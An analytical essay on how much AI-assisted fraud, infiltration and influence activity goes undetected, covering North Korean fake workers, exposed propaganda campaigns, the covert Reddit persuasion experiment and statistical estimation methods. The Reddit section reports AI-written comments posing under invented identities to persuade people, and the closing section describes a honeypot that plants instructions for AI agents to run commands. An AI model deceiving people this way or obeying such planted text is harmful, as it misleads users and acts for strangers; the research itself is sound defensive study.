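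Respondents to a household survey can describe only what they noticed, and they are no better than other victims at telling whether a model wrote an email. Such a survey also leaves out fraud committed against or by companies.

### What Arthur Andersen's collapse exposed

Shareholders are poorly placed to notice when a company falsifies its accounts, because the accounts are their main source of information. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how much of this fraud normally stays hidden. The study covers corporate fraud before modern AI, so its results don't measure how often AI-assisted scams are detected.

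Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, audited the energy company Enron, which went bankrupt in December 2001 after a huge accounting fraud. Prosecutors charged Andersen with obstruction of justice in March 2002 for destroying documents, and by the end of August it had stopped auditing listed companies. Its clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reason to avoid taking responsibility for Andersen's mistakes. Investors, regulators and journalists also examined these companies more closely. Clients of other large auditors did not have to change firms.

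Dyck and colleagues looked at frauds that had started before the collapse. The new scrutiny could not have caused those frauds, but it made them easier to find. Let *f* be the share of companies committing fraud and *d* the chance that somebody detects a fraud in normal times. Among companies with other auditors, the share caught is *f* × *d*. If the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud at Andersen's former clients, the share caught there is simply *f*. Dividing the first by the second leaves *d*:

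*d* = share caught among other companies / share caught among Andersen's former clients

Suppose investigators find fraud at 1% of other companies and 3% of Andersen's former clients. The probability of detection in normal times is then one third, which is what Dyck and colleagues estimated from the real data. Two frauds therefore stayed hidden for every one that came to light. On that basis, they estimated that about 10% of large listed American companies commit securities fraud in an average year, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 14%.

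This estimate assumes that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies. If they were 50% more likely to commit fraud, the 3% in the example would imply that only 2% of other companies committed fraud, and the detection probability would be one half. Dyck and colleagues defend the assumption partly by citing earlier studies, which found that Andersen's clients were no more likely than other companies to have to correct their accounts. Enron was one of Andersen's many clients, so its fraud doesn't show that the others were unusually dishonest.

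The other assumptions probably make the hidden share look too small. New auditors probably didn't find every fraud. If they found 80%, the true share of fraudulent companies in the example would be 3.75%, and the detection probability would fall to about 27%. After Enron, investors were also more suspicious of companies that had never employed Andersen, so the 1% may be higher than in an ordinary year. For these reasons, Dyck and colleagues call their estimate of undetected fraud a lower bound.

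The comparison worked because an outside event made fraud more likely to be detected in one group but not in another. No similar event has yet affected users of AI. A fraud ring has no auditor who might be replaced and no public list of competitors to compare it with.

### AI incidents in company filings

Listed companies in the United States must warn investors about important risks in their filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) checked whether these warnings cover the harms that AI systems have caused. They gathered 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or deployed the systems involved. They then used language models to sort the incidents and warnings into 24 types of risk.

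Company filings from before and after the event were available for 1,901 incidents. In half of these (950), the company did not warn of that type of risk either beforehand or in its next filing. The share was 42% for fraud, scams and manipulation. In most of the fraud incidents, a user or an outsider had misused the company's system, for instance to run deepfake scam advertisements on Facebook. The people who believed the advertisements bore the loss, and investors in the platform had little reason to care.

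Allmendinger and colleagues tested whether a filing mentioned a kind of risk. The law requires a company to mention only risks that matter to a reasonable investor, so an omission is not evidence that the company committed fraud or broke disclosure rules. Every incident in the study was already in a public database, so the figure of half does not measure hidden incidents.

The result also depends on how broadly one defines a warning. The unmentioned share falls to 42% with seven categories of risk instead of 24, and to 26% if a warning about any AI harm counts. Almost half of the valid matches rest on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. The sample also leaves out private companies, including OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. Of the 9,001 incidents, 6,771 involved no company registered with the SEC.

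Companies are warning about more types of AI risk than they used to, and the unmentioned share fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But they still rarely admit to specific incidents, and reported only 33 of the 1,901 (1.7%) in their filings.

Developers' technical documentation does not make up for the missing reports of fraud. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) lists 2,863 distinct risks from the descriptions that developers had published with their models on Hugging Face by July 2024. The study found that both developers and researchers who write about AI risk paid little attention to fraud and manipulation, although malicious use and misinformation made up the largest share of recorded incidents. People who do not expect fraud are less likely to set up ways to detect it.

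### Employees who do not exist

North Korea has placed thousands of technology workers in remote jobs abroad under false identities, and takes most of their pay. A United Nations panel of experts reported in 2024 that they were earning an estimated $250 million to $600 million a year. These workers have a stronger motive for secrecy than most fraudsters because their income lasts only as long as their employers believe the false identities. The employers may notice nothing wrong, since someone is doing the work.

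A typical worker applies with a stolen or borrowed American identity. The employer mails a laptop to a US address, where a paid helper keeps it running alongside many others in what investigators call a laptop farm. The worker controls the laptop from abroad, but the connection appears to come from an American home.

Investigators have uncovered many placements at once by finding the person who helped arrange them. Christina Chapman, who ran a laptop farm in Arizona, helped North Korean workers get jobs at more than 300 American companies between 2020 and 2023, in a scheme that brought in over $17 million. Agents searched the house in October 2023 and seized more than 90 laptops, and in July 2025 a court sentenced Chapman to eight and a half years in prison. In June 2025, the Justice Department announced searches of 29 suspected laptop farms in 16 states. One search can therefore add hundreds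 of companies to the count of those affected, even if the placements took place over several years.

In July 2024 the security training company KnowBe4 hired a software engineer who had passed four video interviews and a background check. The new employee's laptop began loading malware as soon as it arrived, and the company's security software flagged it. The application photograph was a stock picture altered with AI. If the worker had only written code and collected a salary, nothing would have triggered that alert.

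AI helps North Korean workers both apply for jobs and do them. Microsoft reported in June 2025 that these workers were using AI to put their faces on stolen identity documents, and were experimenting with voice-changing software. The FBI describes interviews in which the applicant's lips do not quite match the audio, or a cough is heard but not seen. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that some workers relied on Claude to pass coding tests and do their daily work, and seemed unable to program or write professional English without it. Previously, North Korea had to train people for years to produce a convincing applicant.

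The Chapman scheme began two years before ChatGPT, so AI was not essential to this kind of fraud. It is hard to say how much AI has added, because an employer who discovers a fake employee can examine the laptop and identity papers but usually not the worker's prompts. The security company CrowdStrike counted more than 320 companies that North Korean workers had infiltrated in the year to mid-2025, over three times as many as a year earlier. AI may have let more people do these jobs, but employers and investigators had also begun looking for such workers.

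Better AI could reduce the number of discoveries. Suppose that North Korea keeps 100 such workers employed and replaces any who are caught. If employers discover 5% of them each month, they find five. If AI improves the work enough to halve that rate, employers find only two or three a month, while 100 workers still draw salaries. Each worker then lasts 40 months on average instead of 20.

Loss figures are little help in estimating how much of this fraud goes unreported. The FBI says that fake job interviews do not seem to cause large financial losses, because the aim is generally to get into private computer networks. Victims reported almost $13 million in losses from AI-related employment scams in 2025, but that category probably also includes people cheated by fake employers. A company that paid a fair wage for competent work may not think it lost money, even though its salary payments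 went to a government under sanctions and a stranger had access to its code. Some workers have turned to extortion after being found out, threatening to publish stolen code unless the company pays. An official record might then show the extortion but not the fraud that preceded it.

### Money that somebody misses

North Korea also steals directly, and those thefts are much harder to conceal. In February 2025 its hackers took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. The company announced the loss the same day, and the FBI publicly blamed North Korea within a week. The hackers were as capable as any in this field, but they couldn't keep the theft hidden because Bybit's customers expected to find their money in their accounts.

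The same applies to the $25 million video-call fraud described at the beginning. The employee who made the transfers discovered the deception after checking with head office. AI made the callers convincing during the meeting, but the missing money would still have shown up in the company's accounts.

A large theft can stay hidden while the victim believes the money is safe. Cryptocurrency investment scams cost Americans a reported $7.2 billion in 2025. According to the FBI, the fraudsters show victims imaginary profits on a fake trading platform. Victims usually learn the truth when they try to withdraw their money. Many people being cheated now will therefore appear only in later years' figures, and a new method of fraud may look rarer than it is until its first victims try to withdraw money.

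Thieves can also take sums too small for anyone to check, or open accounts in the names of invented people, who will never complain. Such frauds can add up to a large amount. But anyone who claims that AI-assisted criminals are secretly taking billions from a few companies would need to explain why the companies' accounts still balance.

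## What do exposed influence operations say about the ones not exposed?

Propaganda works only if people see it, so the people running an influence operation cannot hide its posts, videos and articles. They hide who is paying and how the accounts are coordinated. Someone who reads fifty posts praising a minister may have no way of knowing that one person produced them all for a client.

Investigators can uncover a coordinated campaign without learning who is paying for it. Google's *Influence Operations Bulletin Q2 2026* (2026) lists groups of YouTube channels that the company closed for taking part in coordinated campaigns. Of its 55 YouTube entries for May 2026, 30 give no country of origin.

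### How investigators recognise a campaign

Many operators expose a campaign by running all of it on the same equipment. In September 2026 Anthropic described nine influence operations, including about 70 fake news sites that it traced to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. Investigators could connect the sites because the operator had registered the domains within ten weeks and hosted all the sites together. Another clue was that the sites published almost identical articles about Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes one day in September 2025.

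The behaviour of accounts can also reveal coordination. OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026) describes a campaign on X, probably run from China, against American trade policy. The campaign's accounts, and others spreading false claims about ChatGPT, quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours of each other. All of the accounts were created in late 2025 and had few or no followers.

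AI companies can read the operators' prompts, sometimes before a campaign has published anything. Iranian propagandists used foreign phone numbers and VPNs to hide their location from Anthropic, then repeatedly mentioned their institutions and roles in conversations with Claude. An operator in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts but connected to them with a program called "fake_news_3.py".

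A careful operator could avoid most of these clues by registering domains over several years, paying writers to vary the articles and giving each account an ordinary history. These precautions take time and money, so investigators are more likely to catch operators who skimp on them. Running a private model would also hide the prompts.

AI makes some of these precautions easier. A model can express one talking point in fifty ways, so investigators can rely less on repeated text as a clue. It can also prevent mistakes in a foreign language. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a supposedly Israeli group of experts that Russian operators were promoting. An article on its website called Germany's "traffic-light" coalition the "Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for a traffic light. OpenAI thinks the article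 was a machine translation. A current language model would probably have translated the name correctly.

Large organisations make careless mistakes too. According to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026), someone tied to Chinese law enforcement used ChatGPT to polish progress reports on "cyber special operations". The reports described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally run AI models. OpenAI would have had little chance of seeing most of this if the user had edited the reports without ChatGPT.

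### How far the exposed campaigns reached

Investigators usually judge an operation's reach on the six-step scale that Ben Nimmo proposed in *The Breakout Scale* in 2020. Nimmo, who later joined OpenAI, wanted a measure based on data that outsiders can observe and check, because they rarely have reliable information about an operation's goals. The examples below come from reports that OpenAI and Anthropic published between June and October 2026.

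| Category | What observers can see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | Batches of 50 tweets imitating ordinary Kenyans |
| 2 | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one | LKM's sites, with at least 8,913 articles and more than 320 X accounts |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | The Burke Institute campaign, whose Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each |
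| 4 | Uncritical coverage in mainstream media | Russian talking points broadcast daily on a Central African radio station |
| 5 | Amplification by celebrities or other prominent people | A Russian front organisation in Latin America |
| 6 | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | None |

Anthropic rated one of the nine operations Category One, three Category Two, three Category Three and one Category Four. It did not rate the ninth, in which people working for Russian state media used Claude to write news. Most of the content in the nine cases drew little or no genuine engagement, and the widest reach came through state media that already had audiences. This fits Nimmo's 2024 remark, reported in KQED's *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia, China and Israel*, that AI helps propagandists produce more but does not solve their main problem, distribution.

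None of the five operations in OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) was rated above Category Two. In October 2026 the company reported its first Category Five case, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Russian operators ran a "Social Research Center" whose Latin American employees apparently did not know whom they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to help script audio recordings and forge documents that they passed off as leaks. Fact-checkers and officials publicly rebutted some of these false claims after they had spread. But OpenAI mostly saw the operators using ChatGPT to write reports to a superior, so the high rating is weak evidence of how much AI contributed.

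An Iranian campaign that OpenAI exposed at the same time shows how engagement figures can mislead. As Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, the operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles with about a dozen publications, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. They also wrote social media comments, which attracted few likes, views or replies. Anyone who found only the comments would have called the campaign a failure. The number of people who read the articles is unknown, and follower counts are a poor guide because most of a publication's followers do not read any given piece.

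Google's bulletin is even less informative about influence, because its April and May entries give the number of channels in each campaign but not how many people watched them. The entries total about 4,800 channels in April and 8,400 in May. More than 90% of the increase comes from a single long-running Chinese network, whose channels may have had hardly any viewers.

The Breakout Scale suits campaigns that try to reach as many people as possible, but *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that it works less well for those that depend on personal relationships or on joining a community. In one of Anthropic's cases, people linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group had Claude imitate a real activist on Telegram and hold political conversations with the activist's contacts, who apparently did not know that AI was involved. Anthropic put the operation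 in Category Two, a rating that does not depend on how many minds those conversations changed.

### Does low engagement mean that AI propaganda fails?

Most exposed campaigns drew little engagement, but this doesn't establish that AI propaganda doesn't work. Many of these campaigns did fail, but some never had time to find an audience. Anthropic says it disrupted the LKM network early. The network's eventual audience is therefore censored in the statistical sense, like the working life of a part that an engineer replaces before it fails.

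The conclusion extends to hidden campaigns only if a campaign's chance of exposure is unrelated to its success. The two could be related in either direction. Skilled operators may be better at both avoiding investigators and finding an audience, but a campaign that finds a large audience also attracts journalists and fact-checkers, as the false claims in Latin America did.

Suppose there are 80 clumsy campaigns, four of which reach a large audience, and 20 careful ones, ten of which do. The true success rate is 14%. The table shows what the record would contain if investigators exposed half of the clumsy campaigns and a tenth of the careful ones, and what it would contain if they instead exposed half of the successful campaigns and a tenth of the others.

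| | Success rate among exposed campaigns | Success rate among hidden campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Careful campaigns are harder to find | 3 of 42 (7%) | 11 of 58 (19%) |
| Successful campaigns are easier to find | 7 of about 16 (45%) | 7 of about 84 (8%) |

The exposed campaigns alone cannot show which row is closer to the truth. It probably also depends on who finds the campaign. Journalists are most likely to notice a story once it has spread, so the second row may describe the campaigns they uncover. An AI company that catches a campaign still in preparation could easily have been alerted by the operators' carelessness, but not by the campaign's success. The low engagement that AI companies report is therefore weak evidence about the campaigns they miss.

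### What GoLaxy's documents describe

A leak of internal documents exposed GoLaxy, a Beijing company, without anyone having to recognise a fake account. A research institute affiliated with the Chinese Academy of Sciences founded the company in 2010, according to Defense One (2025). Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University obtained 399 pages of the documents and described them publicly in August 2025.

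The documents concern a "Smart Propaganda System", or GoPro. According to Lawfare, it collects millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles and generates resilient fake personas. A system like this could tailor messages to individuals, so investigators would have less repeated text to find.

GoLaxy reportedly tracked 180,000 Twitter accounts in 2020 for a campaign about Hong Kong, according to the AI Incident Database's *GoLaxy GoPro*. The documents also cover work on Taiwan. DiMolfetta's *Researchers detail new 'gray zone conflict' in AI-driven Chinese propaganda* reports that the company had profiles of at least 117 sitting members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American political and thought leaders.

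The profiles do not prove that GoLaxy ran a campaign, however, and The Record says only that the company was "possibly" at work in the United States. GoLaxy has denied running a network of fake accounts. Defense One notes that the documents indicate the company worked with senior Chinese intelligence, party and military bodies, but that nobody has publicly confirmed that the government directly controls it.

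The documents also include GoLaxy's account of its own product. German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) describes a Chinese industry in which private firms provide tools and services for censorship, surveillance and propaganda. Firms that compete for such contracts have reason to exaggerate what they can do. Although the documents are poor evidence that GoLaxy's campaigns changed anyone's mind, they are good evidence that a well-connected company wanted to run campaigns that would be hard to recognise. It is therefore risky to treat clumsy campaigns as typical.

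### The undisclosed experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich measured how well AI-written comments persuaded people who did not know they were in an experiment. From November 2024 to March 2025, they posted the comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with 3.8 million members. People there state an opinion, invite others to change it, and award a "delta" to any comment that succeeds.

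The team used 34 accounts to post more than a thousand comments. Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* reports that researchers reviewed each comment for harmful or unethical content before posting it. Some of the approved comments were written under invented identities. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* lists a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

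The researchers' draft paper compares three ways of writing comments. A model that saw only the post it was answering won deltas about 17% of the time. Another model also received guesses about the poster's age, gender and politics, which a separate model had drawn from the person's earlier posts, and it won deltas about 18% of the time. A third, trained on comments that had previously won deltas, won them about 9% of the time. The rate for human commenters was about 3%. PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment* put the models' advantage at three to six times. Personal details made almost no difference, which is some reason to doubt that GoLaxy's profiles would be as powerful as they sound.

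Reddit's automated spam filters eventually hid posts from 21 of the 34 accounts in the experiment, according to Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive, unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*. But Reddit said it had not known about the experiment, and it had caught these accounts as spam without recognising that they belonged together. The moderators found out when the researchers emailed them, which a propagandist would not have done.

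The persuasion result is less certain. People on this forum have asked strangers to change their minds, which few voters do. A delta records a concession made during a discussion, and the change of opinion may not have lasted. The researchers did not randomly assign posts to human or AI commenters. The AI could also invent a relevant life story whenever one would help, which an honest human commenter could not do, so part of its advantage may have come from lying. The results never went through peer review, because the university said they would not be published.

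Many people objected to the researchers' methods because they had experimented on people without consent, inferred personal traits from their posts and broken the forum's rule against undisclosed AI comments. Somebody describing a real trauma might have confided in an AI posing as a counsellor. Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" (Ho, 2025, *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum*), and the company announced legal demands. The university stood by its approval of the study but gave the lead researcher a warning (Retraction Watch, 2025, *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*).

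The researchers apologised for breaking the rules but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it, according to eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*. The moderators replied that OpenAI had studied persuasion using an offline copy of the forum, without deceiving anyone. That is a strong objection to the experiment as a test of persuasiveness. An offline study could not have tested whether Reddit would notice the accounts, but the researchers could have asked Reddit's permission to test that.

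### Reasons to expect small effects

A campaign can reach millions of people and still change few minds. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that influence can be measured only by comparing people's behaviour with what they would probably have done without the campaign. Follower counts and breakout categories do not include this comparison.

Studies that do attempt it mostly find little change. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on canvassing, phone calls, post and other ways of contacting American voters. For general elections, their best estimate of the average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero.

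In a 2023 study, Gregory Eady and colleagues compared the survey answers of about 1,500 American Twitter users with the posts from covert Russian influence accounts that had appeared in their feeds during the 2016 election. One percent of the users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and strong Republicans saw the most. The study found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. This is better evidence for small effects than low engagement is, because the Russian accounts reached a large audience.

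Evidence from exposed operations may not apply to private conversations. In a 2025 experiment with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that talking with an AI model shifted political opinions more than reading a fixed message did. But those participants had agreed to take part, while a covert operator has to get strangers to reply and then keep them talking.

Operators also tend to overstate their success to the people who pay them. An Istanbul technology company used Claude to build an election-manipulation service aimed mainly at Malaysia, with about a thousand fake X accounts. Its dashboard showed figures in the millions for a senior Malaysian official's account, but Anthropic could not verify them. The dashboard also had a setting for how many artificial views each target should receive, so a client who judged the service by its views would have been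 relying on a number the company could choose.

Leaked documents show that the Social Design Agency, a Russian propaganda contractor, exaggerated its success in a subtler way. Thomas Rid, a historian of disinformation, analysed the documents in 2024 and found that the agency presented Western reports and warnings about its campaigns as proof that they were working. So although exposure ends a fraud, it could help this contractor keep its funding.

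Fear of hidden campaigns can serve propagandists even when the campaigns hardly exist. Just before the 2018 midterm elections in the United States, people claiming to represent Russia's Internet Research Agency boasted on a website that their fake accounts would decide the result. Facebook had already blocked most of the accounts listed there. People who believed such a claim might distrust a fair election or dismiss real opponents as bots. Anyone who warns of powerful hidden campaigns without evidence of their effects risks helping propagandists in the same way.

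### Fewer people looking

The number of exposed campaigns also depends on how many investigators are looking for them, and the US government cut several of its teams in 2025. The Justice Department disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in February. In April the State Department closed the office that had replaced its Global Engagement Center, which tracked foreign propaganda, and in August the director of national intelligence announced plans to wind down the Foreign Malign Influence Center. Officials argued that such work had led to the censorship of Americans or was already being done elsewhere.

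Access to platform data has narrowed in some ways and widened in others. Meta closed CrowdTangle, which researchers used to follow public posts on Facebook and Instagram, in August 2024. Since October 2025, EU rules have let approved researchers request non-public data from the largest platforms, and in December 2025 the EU fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing access to public data. X began showing the country where an account is based in November 2025, although a VPN can make the listed country wrong.

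Google still publishes its removals every quarter. PPC Land's *Google terminates over 18,500 channels in Q3 2025 influence operations* reports that Google removed 18,532 YouTube channels that quarter. OpenAI and Anthropic also publish reports, but neither company can see a whole campaign. Anthropic says that it can no longer see an operation once the content is live, and that it then relies on public reporting, open-source research and data from other companies.

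Outsiders also help companies find campaigns. Anthropic learned of the Central African operation from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner, and of the Kenyan one from OpenAI. Google credited the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab with leads on two sets of websites it blocked in May 2026, and Meta with a lead on a third. If investigative groups like these lose their funding or their access to data, companies will probably expose fewer campaigns, even if propagandists are running as many as before.

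## Can the hidden part be estimated?

Other fields have methods for estimating what a record leaves out. Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake without catching them all, and tax authorities estimate undeclared income. Every such method relies on an assumption about the missing cases, and actors who can choose how visible they are tend to make that assumption false.

### Two lists and their overlap

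Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and later catching a second batch. The share of marked fish in the second batch is roughly the share of the population caught the first time. This method, called capture-recapture, also works with lists of cases.

Suppose one list of AI-assisted operations has 60 cases, another has 50, and 20 are on both. The first list includes 20 of the second list's 50 cases, or 40%. If it also includes 40% of all operations, the total is:

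60 × 50 / 20 = 150

Together, the lists name 90 different operations, so the estimate implies that 60 are hidden. Statisticians call this formula the Lincoln-Petersen estimator, as *Estimation of population size based on capture recapture designs* (2021) notes.

Suppose there are 300 more operations, run so carefully that they could not appear on either list. The lists and their overlap stay the same, so the estimate is still 150, although the true total is 450. Capture-recapture can estimate only the number of cases that had some chance of appearing on the lists.

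*Bias correction in multiple-systems estimation* (2023) gives three standard conditions: the population does not change during the study, analysts can match the same case across lists, and every case has the same chance of appearing on a given list. The simple formula also requires the lists to be independent, meaning that a case's presence on one does not affect its chance of appearing on the other.

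Matching is hard when each organisation sees a different part of an operation. Microsoft and Anthropic both described the hotel WiFi campaign, and an analyst could easily have counted it twice. In the example, missing half of the 20 matches would double the estimate to 300. Shared tips lower the estimate. Anthropic learned of the Kenyan influence operation from OpenAI, so the same case reached both companies' records. If tips raised the overlap from 20 to 40 while the lists stayed the same length, the estimate would fall to 75, only five more than the 70 distinct operations on the two lists.

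The least realistic condition is that every case has an equal chance of being recorded. *One-step Estimation of Networked Population Size* (2017) notes that official records such as police arrests and hospital admissions are seldom random samples of hidden populations. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) warns that assuming equal chances can bias the estimated total in arbitrary ways.

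The earlier invented example, with 1,000 low-skilled operations (20% detected) and 100 capable ones (2% detected), shows how this can happen. Two independent lists with those detection rates would have about 202 cases each and share about 40. The resulting estimate of 1,019 is close to the true total of 1,100, but it exceeds the number of low-skilled operations by only 19, when there are 100 capable ones. Analysing the capable operations separately would not help, because each list would have about two of them, almost certainly with none in common, and the formula would divide by zero.

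### The same data, any total

Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, explain why a better fit to the data cannot solve this problem. An analyst has to assume some relationship between the cases on the lists and those missing from them. Models with different assumptions can fit the lists equally well and give arbitrarily different totals.

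The example needs only one extra number to show this. Forty operations are only on the first list, 30 are only on the second and 20 are on both. Let *θ* be the odds that a case on the first list is also on the second, divided by the same odds for a case that is not on the first. Then:

hidden cases = *θ* × (40 × 30) / 20 = 60*θ*

If the lists are independent, *θ* is 1, so there are 60 hidden cases and the total is the original 150. If *θ* is 6, there are 360 hidden cases and the total is 450. The lists provide no evidence for one value over the other, because *θ* changes only the number of cases that nobody has seen.

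A third list would let the analyst allow for dependence between any two lists, but only by making a new assumption about how all three interact. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues demonstrate their approach on civilian deaths in the Kosovo war. They accept that some datasets will not support any of the available assumptions, and say that researchers should not produce an estimate in that case.

### A nearly complete record of zero-days?

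Public lists of zero-days can look complete for this reason. *Zero Day Attacks* (Jibunoh, Khanchi and Makanju, 2026) compared three of them. Google's Project Zero, a team of security researchers, had recorded 380 exploited zero-days since 2014. A database called ZERO-DAY-CZ had 892, going back to 2006. The third was the paper's own list of 42 recent attacks.

Jibunoh and colleagues count 937 different flaws. They report that Project Zero and ZERO-DAY-CZ share 354 flaws, ZERO-DAY-CZ and the researchers' list share 25, and Project Zero and the researchers' list share one more. These overlaps imply a total of 934, a trivial difference.

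For the two large lists, the capture-recapture formula gives 380 × 892 / 354, or about 958 zero-days. The lists contain 918 between them, so only about 40 would be missing. A proper calculation would use only the years that both lists cover, but the record would still look nearly complete, because ZERO-DAY-CZ includes 93% of Project Zero's entries.

Both lists of zero-days depend on public disclosure, so one announcement from a vendor can put a flaw on both, and a flaw that nobody has announced will be on neither. The overlap therefore mostly measures how thoroughly the two compilers follow the same announcements, and it doesn't show that the world has overlooked only 40 zero-days.

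Using the researchers' own list as the second list gives a much higher estimate. Only 26 of its 42 flaws are on either of the large lists, so the estimate becomes 918 × 42 / 26, or about 1,483. Part of the difference comes from the seven hardware flaws among the 42. Neither large list has any hardware flaws, although Google indicates that hardware is within Project Zero's scope. Without those seven, the estimate is about 1,236.

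None of these totals is very reliable. The 42 attacks span about four years, and the researchers took some of them from Project Zero, which inflates the overlap. All 42 were also public. But the hardware flaws are a real example of two lists missing an entire group while agreeing on nearly everything else.

Attackers have used some fixed number of zero-days, so an estimate of that number has a definite target. Spring (2023) argues in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* that the supply of undiscovered flaws, by contrast, is essentially unlimited in practice. The argument rests partly on Rice's theorem, which rules out any general procedure for deciding how programs will behave. The theorem does not show that a particular program has many flaws, but each update can add new ones, so the population is not closed in the way capture-recapture requires.

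### Bounds that assume nothing about unseen cases

An analyst can also make no assumptions about the hidden cases. Suppose that victims report 20% of events and that 10% of the reported events involve capable actors. Those reported cases make up 2% of all events. Anywhere from none to all of the unreported 80% could also involve capable actors, so the true share of events involving them lies between 2% and 82%.

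The economist Charles Manski developed this approach, and *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) lists it among the methods that researchers could apply to incident databases. The range is 80 percentage points wide because 80 percent of events were not reported. Ten times as many reports would not narrow it if victims still reported only a fifth of events.

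Further assumptions do narrow it, and the table shows how much each one contributes.

| Assumption about capable actors' events | Possible share of all events |
|---|---|
| None | 2% to 82% |
| No more likely to be reported than other events | 10% to 82% |
| Also at most ten times less likely to be reported | 10% to 53% |
| Exactly as likely to be reported | 10% |

Most readers would probably accept the second row. The third row depends on a limit that capable actors can push further by being more careful, and people assume the last row when they treat a record as typical.

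Even the widest range depends on knowing that victims report 20% of events. Crime surveys can supply such a rate for frauds that victims notice, but companies can't tell a survey about intrusions they never discovered. Without the rate, the range runs from almost 0% to almost 100%. The method also works better for shares than for totals, because a share can't exceed 100%, while nothing in the data limits how much money the unreported events cost.

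### Random audits

The most direct way to estimate hidden harm is to look for it in a random sample. The US tax authority audits a random sample of returns because auditing only suspicious ones would give a distorted picture of the rest. Security investigators could likewise examine a random sample of company networks.

Suppose auditors check 500 of 10,000 organisations and find intruders in ten. That 2% rate suggests about 200 intrusions among all 10,000, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 100 to 365. If the public record has only 20 intrusions at these organisations, the detection probability is about 10%.

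This works only if the auditors find the intrusions that exist. Even auditors may miss an intruder who erased the logs, so the 2% is a minimum. The audit must also be a surprise, because a spy who reads an executive's mail might see the message arranging it and leave before the auditors arrive.

Operations against a few chosen targets pose a different problem. If a state service has broken into just five of the 10,000 organisations, a random sample of 500 has only a 23% chance of including any of them. Even if 500 audits found no intruders, there could still be about 60 intrusions overall. Auditors can do better by sampling likely targets, such as defence suppliers, more heavily and then adjusting the estimate for the oversampling, but only if they guess the likely targets correctly.

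AI companies could audit a random sample of accounts, including those that no filter has flagged. Reviewers would need to see each account's activity over weeks, because the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign split its work into requests that looked innocent individually. Such an audit would seriously intrude on customers' privacy, and it would still miss everyone who uses a private model.

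### Estimating offending and detection together

*Detection Controlled Estimation* (1990), by the economist Jonathan Feinstein, presents a method for cases where researchers have only ordinary records but know that investigators looked harder in some places than in others. Like the Arthur Andersen study, it treats the rate of recorded offences as the true rate multiplied by the probability of detection. To separate the two, an analyst needs a factor that affects detection but not offending. Inspectors' experience may qualify if offenders don't know which inspector they will get.

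Suppose investigators find intrusions at 1% of companies that keep their logs for a month and at 3% of otherwise similar companies that keep them for a year. If intruders ignore how long a company keeps its logs, the longer period makes detection three times as likely. At least 3% of companies in each group must then have had an intruder. Estimating the actual rate requires a further assumption, such as perfect detection in the group with better logs. The Arthur Andersen study used that assumption for the collapsed firm's former clients.

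Capable actors may prefer companies with poor logs. If they break into 10% of those companies and 5% of the others, and investigators catch 10% of the intrusions in the first group and 60% in the second, the recorded rates will be the same 1% and 3%. The analyst will conclude that better logs triple detection, when they actually increase it sixfold, and will put the minimum intrusion rate for companies with poor logs at 3%, when the true rate is 10%. The bias can also run the other way, since companies with more to steal may both keep better logs and attract more intruders.

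### Decoys built to catch AI agents

Defenders can set up a fake target, called a honeypot, and wait for attackers instead of searching for them. Nobody has a legitimate reason to break into a honeypot, so nearly every attempt is hostile or at least uninvited.

Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, built a honeypot that could distinguish AI agents from other visitors. They put deliberately weak servers online and hid instructions in the text the servers displayed, such as a request that any language model reading it run a particular command. Conventional attack programs cannot understand such a request, and people need several seconds to read it and type, whereas the researchers' test agents typically answered within 1.7 seconds. The researchers therefore classified visitors that followed the instructions as potential AI agents, and those that also did so quickly as confirmed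 AI agents.

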